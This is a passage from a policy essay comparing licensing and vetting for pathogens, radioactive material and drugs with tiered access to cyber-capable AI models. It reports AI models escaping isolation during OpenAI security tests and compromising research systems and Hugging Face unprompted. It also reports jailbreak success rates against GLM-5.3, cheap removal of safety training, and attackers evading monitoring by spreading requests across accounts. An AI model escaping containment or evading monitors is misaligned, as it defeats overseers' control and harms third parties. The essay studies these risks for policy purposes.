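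The FBI did not yet check individual laboratory workers in 2001, so the anthrax letters sent that year are not evidence that its check failed. But a search for convictions could not stop a scientist with a clean record, just as vetting Glasswing's partners did not stop a Discord group from getting a contractor's genuine credentials. A short list of approved people reduces the number who could misuse a pathogen, but it does not make each of them trustworthy. If one approved person in 10,000 turned to misuse each year (an invented rate), the 8,902 people with access in 2024 would produce about nine cases in a decade, and a single case could be a disaster.

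The government later added rules aimed at insiders. It had been applying the same controls to every listed pathogen, and in 2009 its scientific advisers recommended shortening the list or ranking it by risk. An executive order in 2010 created Tier 1 for the pathogens and toxins most likely to cause mass casualties or great economic damage. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations could hold them. These organisations must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also train staff every year to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, put three physical barriers around the material, and restrict access outside working hours to people with specific approval.

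Colleagues may notice threats, erratic behaviour or unexplained night work that would not appear in a criminal record. But they may hesitate to report a friend, and a laboratory that removes its leading scientist can lose a project. The annual report includes the number of people the FBI rejected but not the number employers found unsuitable, so outsiders cannot tell how often the added checks stop anyone.

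### Undercover buyers of radioactive material

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and construction and engineering firms use it to test soil and welds. A terrorist could scatter it with explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users in some states, while 40 "agreement states" license their own. Regulators sort quantities into five categories, of which 1 and 2 are the most dangerous. Handling a category 3 quantity for several hours could cause permanent injury.

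GAO, the congressional auditor, first tested the licensing system with invented companies in 2007. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee that investigators had sent almost identical applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and to an agreement state, each from a company that existed only on paper. An NRC examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a promise to bring equipment back to the company's nonexistent office. The licence arrived about four weeks after the investigators applied. They altered it to raise the permitted quantity of radioactive material, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. One offered a discount for a larger order. The state's examiner said she would visit the office before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew their application.

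The NRC suspended its licensing programme within days of hearing the results. It then required new applicants for these materials to receive a visit or prove in person that they were genuine. In its public reply, the NRC (2007) played down the danger, comparing the radiation from such a bomb to that of a medical scan.

An independent panel also blamed the agency's openness. It found that the investigators had learned from public guidance how to write a credible application and what NRC staff would do with it, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). The panel recommended that the agency consider removing information that would help a malicious applicant. But publishing a requirement does little harm if an applicant cannot meet it just by writing a better application. In the state process, the investigators withdrew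 after the examiner told them exactly what she would do next.

The second round of tests showed that a visit can also fail. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies and rented an empty office for each, without trying to make it look like a working business. At two of the offices, the visiting officials asked enough questions to stop the company from getting a licence. At the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company was licensed. The investigators then got commitments from sellers for several category 3 quantities that added up to a category 2 quantity, much as smurfs keep each purchase of cold medicine below the limit. The NRC responded by writing to the agreement states and providing more training on visits. Since 2019 its guidance has required regulators to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask about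 security.

In the latest test, investigators avoided the regulators. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that they created five shell companies with websites and made counterfeit licences from images online. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how two American vendors accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 quantities of radioactive material. An investigator met each delivery and refused it, so the material never left the control of the vendor or shipper. Site visits could not have prevented this because no one had applied for a licence. The vendors could have detected the forgeries by contacting the office that supposedly issued the licences, but the law did not require them to do so for category 3.

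A foreign vendor did make that check by contacting the agreement state, which realised the licence was fake and alerted the FBI. American rules did not require the vendor to check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

These tests are too few to give a failure rate, and they do not show how often criminals have tried the same thing. But they expose weaknesses that incident reports can miss and show which check failed. An AI company could commission similar tests, in which outsiders apply for access on behalf of a fake security firm.

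### The check that sellers still do not have to make

In December 2021, before GAO published its 2022 results, the NRC's commissioners directed staff to draft a rule requiring sellers to confirm category 3 licences online or with the regulator. The draft failed in March 2024, when the commissioners split two to two. The same split had blocked a plan in 2009 to track category 3 material nationally.

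The update attached to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) records no further action by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on features that would make licences harder to forge, such as QR codes, and expected to finish it in early 2027. GAO's 2024 follow-up, which has the same main title, asked Congress to consider making the NRC require stronger checks.

The two agencies disagree about how much harm a category 3 quantity could do. When it sets security rules, the NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects of radiation, which are unlikely even with much larger quantities. GAO also counts the cost of evacuations, clean-up and closed buildings. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and led to $156 million in clean-up and other costs.

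GAO has the better argument, since contacting the issuer is a small burden on a seller compared with an accident of that size. The checks would still make work for both sellers and state offices. In 2022, 30 of the 39 agreement states at the time did not enter their category 3 licences in the national database, so many sellers would have had to contact the states directly.

### Rechecking people who already have access

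Confirming a licence does not prevent theft by the licence holder's employees. In April 2019, after a two-hour standoff, police arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his workplace in Arizona. According to a court filing that GAO cites, he intended to release the material at a shopping mall. NRC officials told GAO of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990.

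Employers must run a background investigation, including an FBI fingerprint check, on anyone who will have unsupervised access to category 1 or 2 quantities of radioactive material, and must repeat it every ten years. In April 2026 the NRC proposed ending the repeat investigations. Its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) says they have not led any employer to withdraw a person's access since the requirement took effect in 2013. Employers would still have to withdraw access from people who no longer qualified.

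The lack of withdrawals suggests that the rechecks achieve little, but this may be because they happen only every ten years. By then, an employer may already have learned of an arrest, or the employee may have left. The FBI rechecks people who work with select agents every three years, and the NRC could have considered shortening its interval as well as abolishing the rechecks.

The proposal would also end a weekly check that category 2 material is still in place. The NRC introduced that check to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed. It now argues that workers use many of the devices containing this material daily and would soon notice if one were missing. That is reasonable for equipment in constant use, but less so for a device stored for months. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026),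 a nuclear energy think tank.

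## Where the comparison with drugs holds for AI and where it fails

The comparison with drugs and other controlled materials works best when customers apply for access, because AI companies check similar documents and face the same forged identities and straw buyers. It is less reliable once someone has access. A hospital that finds its radioactive source still in place can be fairly sure that nobody has taken it, but an AI company has no equivalent check, because nothing goes missing when someone borrows a login.

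### What leaks and how far it spreads

The central pharmacy for sodium oxybate could count every bottle it shipped and every bottle lost in delivery. A patient who sells part of a bottle has less left to take, and may reveal the sale by asking for an early refill. An AI user who shares an account still has full use of it. The developer can count requests and notice a sudden jump, but may still miss the sharing, because two people on one account may make fewer requests than one busy penetration tester.

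A cap on requests is also a poor equivalent of a cap on pills, because harm is not proportional to use. An attacker may get nothing useful from a thousand requests, and the next one may produce an exploit for a program that millions of people run. Anyone can then copy that exploit without using the model. Pathogens are a closer comparison than pills in this respect, since a thief can grow more from a tiny sample.

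Unlike a microbe, an exploit loses its value as users install the fix. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Restricting access to Mythos therefore cannot contain everything its users discover, because defenders have to publish fixes, and attackers can study those with a model that anyone can download.

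The benefits of access also spread, since one repair to a shared program protects everyone who installs it, whereas a medicine helps the patient who takes it. Turning away a second researcher who would have scanned the same program therefore does less harm than turning away a second patient. The worked example treated every wrongful exclusion as equally harmful, which overstates the loss for widely shared software but not for a firm that writes its own code, since nobody else is likely to scan that code.

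AI agents can also cause a security breach on their own, which drugs cannot do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal security tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Better checks on users would not have prevented this, because no outside user was involved.

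### Watching each use

A pharmacy learns what happens to a drug after delivery mainly when someone reports it. A company that hosts its own model can inspect every request and immediately slow down, restrict or close an account, whereas the DEA once took 20 months to end a dangerous doctor's registration. This ability to monitor use and respond quickly is the biggest advantage AI companies have over drug regulators, though closing an account does not remove an exploit the user has already saved.

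In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the maturity of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a running model. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonably consistent, though the sample is small.

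Existing controls may not stop a capable opponent. Ansari found that they were ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and that none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Even on a cooperative company's servers, an attacker can spread requests across many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. The Discord group with access to Mythos Preview escaped notice without using this tactic.

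Privacy terms limit monitoring further. Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Automatic filters can still check each request, but investigators cannot search a month of requests for patterns. Anthropic still allows such terms for some verified Mythos customers. OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, lists "preserving visibility and control in deployment" as one of five priorities.

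Customers have good reason to resist having their requests stored. A testing firm's requests may describe flaws that its clients have not repaired, so a store of every verified user's requests would be very valuable to a thief. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a model's training, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped. A developer can keep the records for less time or limit which staff may read them, but either step makes slow, careful misuse harder to reconstruct.

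### How far behind the free substitutes are

Imported methamphetamine replaced the supply from labs that had been shut down, and an open-weight model can similarly replace a restricted one. Open-weight models are easier to supply than drugs, because smugglers must bring in every shipment, while a model uploaded once stays available to everyone. After release, the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

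The important question is how long an open-weight substitute takes to arrive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

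The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was still far behind those models on offensive tasks, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with such tasks.

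By mid-September, GLM-5.3 had followed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In May, Epoch AI reported a shorter average lag for models' general ability.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
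| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the lag grew between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The institute made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

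Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 the kind of model it had been preparing for. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the model, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and benefits from this comparison, but government testers had already found weak safeguards on other open models.

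GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview overall. If Barry counts the lag from GLM-5.3's release, the closed models that GLM-5.3 matches date from before Mythos Preview was announced in April. A model can catch up at writing exploits and still trail on the other tasks in an index.

Closed models have moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the hardened network, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will reach that level by about the middle of 2027. But AISI has cautioned that past lags do not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

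### How long a gate is worth its cost

The restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders roughly five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. An article in Lawfare compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but cures nothing. Defenders used the time unevenly. Mozilla quickly repaired the flaws it found in Firefox, but in November most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Slow admission also shortens the lead, since a testing firm that waits three weeks for approval loses about a seventh of a five-month head start.

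When an open-weight model catches up, the gate can prevent only the harm that the restricted model would add beyond it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling a model to anyone would add 100 units of harm a month, and that a gate prevents 80 of them but causes 30 through delays, paperwork and excluded defenders. The gate is clearly worthwhile. Then an open-weight model gives attackers three-quarters of the same ability. Selling the restricted model to anyone would now add only 25 units of harm. The gate would prevent 20 of them but still cause 30, so it would do more harm than it prevents.

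Excluded defenders can also use the substitute, which reduces the harm the gate does to them. If that cuts the harm from 30 to 15, the gate becomes worth keeping, but only barely. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that some security vendors are already running open-weight models themselves because hosted models refuse their requests. This helps a vendor with engineers and its own hardware much more than it helps a small hospital.

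The time open models take to match a new capability therefore supports restricting access strictly at first and loosening the restrictions once they have caught up. A developer that keeps releasing better models may always have something worth restricting, but it should not restrict the same model or block the same tasks for years. The right time to loosen restrictions depends on tests of what attackers can do with open models, so a fixed six-month period would be too crude.

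Joshua Saxe would remove most of the restrictions now. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that attackers will avoid closed models, which specialist teams watch for abuse, and will modify open ones instead. He also argues that defenders outnumber attackers, control the software under attack and have more computing power, so he wants strong closed models to be widely available, with monitoring. R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* similarly argues that tiered access shuts out defenders who were not selected and still fails to keep capable models from attackers.

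Both arguments have become stronger since the release of GLM-5.3, but they understate the lag between closed and open-weight models. When Saxe wrote in July, no open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and none is known to have broken into the institute's hardened network since. The illegal market in model access also shows that some attackers want hosted models. Defenders control the software, as Saxe rightly says, but many could not keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported.

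Some supporters of open models have also had doubts. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October. The disclosures came soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the timing does not show that the model caused them, since defenders with restricted models were also finding many flaws.

### Results without the model

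Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, gives customers some of the benefit of Mythos without letting them prompt it directly. An administrator at a company with a Claude Enterprise plan turns the scanner on, and a user picks a code repository to scan. According to Anthropic's August description, Mythos 5 reads the code, and the customer receives each flaw's category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. Users can then work on the fix in Claude Code, but only with models their company can already use. A person must approve every patch.

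Claude Security resembles a methadone clinic that watches patients swallow each dose, because customers benefit from Mythos without getting direct access to the model that they could pass on. Someone who steals a Claude Security login cannot ask Mythos for an exploit or direct it at a live network, so the theft is much less serious than the theft of a Mythos account.

The comparison with supervised doses fails because customers keep the scanner's findings. An attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws, and an open-weight model might turn some of them into exploits, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that customers own, but its announcement does not explain how it verifies ownership. Verifying ownership matters more than verifying the customer's identity, because a thief could use the scanner to find flaws in a company's stolen source code.

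Defenders also do much more than scan source code. An incident responder may have to analyse malware or trace an intruder through a network, and a penetration tester has to show that an attack works. A working exploit would also help maintainers, because a confidence rating cannot fully separate real flaws from false reports like those curl's maintainer had to check.

Whoever controls the model could extend the approach by running the penetration test and giving the client a report. A government or developer could offer this to a power company that would never qualify for direct access. Someone would still have to choose whom to test first, and the tester would learn every client's weaknesses.

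### Proposals for tiers

Differential access is a strategy for giving defenders more benefit from a dangerous capability than attackers can get. It includes three approaches, which developers can combine.

| Approach | Capability it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, or already matched by open models | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Identified users, with controls on what each can do |
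| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as abilities close to a hostile state's | A few vetted defenders or, at the extreme, only developers and governments |

The developer also judges defenders on how much others depend on them and how securely they could use the model. A large cloud company scores well on both, while a rural water utility may be vital but have no security staff. Under this strategy, the utility should still get help, for example through a security contractor or a less powerful tool. Project Glasswing began close to "deny by default", and Daybreak's Blue tier is a form of managed access. The strategy's main strength is that it accounts for substitutes, because the developer can move a capability to a looser approach when open models match it.

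Toh and Jain propose that regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and can include open-weight models. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks and usage records that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, only for approved purposes, and nobody could download them.

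A system gets a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). Its overall tier is the highest of the four, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S), so a company cannot get a powerful hacking model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. But the rule could put ordinary products in a higher tier too, because Toh and Jain count long periods of independent work as a reason for Tier 3, and many programming agents now work that way.

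Toh and Jain add that access should narrow as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and widen with proof of safety. They don't say by how much, so regulators would have to set the actual limits. None of the four measures accounts for what attackers can already download. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish powerful models anyway, but their formula would still keep a model in Tier 3 even if an equally capable one were available to download.

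Giving the job to regulators would remove a developer's temptation to favour paying customers. For this to work, regulators would have to be more open than the US government has been about its partner list. Countries would also have to agree on the tiers, or a developer could release its model in the most permissive country.

In its blueprint for cyber defenders, published on October 21, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders have an advantage. It asks governments to impose security duties on developers, services that run models, companies that build products with them, and users. OpenAI's April plan had already proposed extending access to government bodies at every level and to smaller infrastructure providers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

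Duties on hosting services could cover copies of a model that the developer's own access tiers don't. A company that rents out GLM-5.3, for example, could be required to watch for misuse even though Zhipu no longer controls the copy. An attacker who runs the model on private hardware would avoid this monitoring, but would have to pay for and manage that hardware. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such duties, because they would add costs for services that sell cheaper open-weight models.

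### Admission and safe use

*The waitlist is not the control*, an opinion piece by Nik Kale (2026), challenges a basic assumption of all these tiers. It argues that a vendor's decision to admit a company does not show that the company is ready to use the model, and that businesses need their own controls. An honest, well-known firm could still let an agent attack the wrong network or leave its findings in an unprotected folder. The fentanyl programme had the same weakness, since passing its test did not make doctors prescribe safely. OpenAI's own agents broke out of a security test, even though OpenAI knows far more about the models than most customers do.

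A defender of access tiers can reply that admission may include conditions on how the customer works, such as Anthropic's device and network rules for Red Team applicants. Anthropic can also monitor what customers do and withdraw their access, whereas the fentanyl manufacturers could not monitor or withdraw each dose. A customer's internal controls cannot replace the entry check, because a criminal company may run its operations carefully.

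This reply convincingly defends having an entry check, but it concedes Kale's main point. The fentanyl programme became stricter when pharmacists had to verify a patient's tolerance themselves, whereas Anthropic still relies on applicants to attest to many of their own controls. Anthropic could check usage records to see whether customers keep those promises, but it would have few records for customers with no-retention terms.
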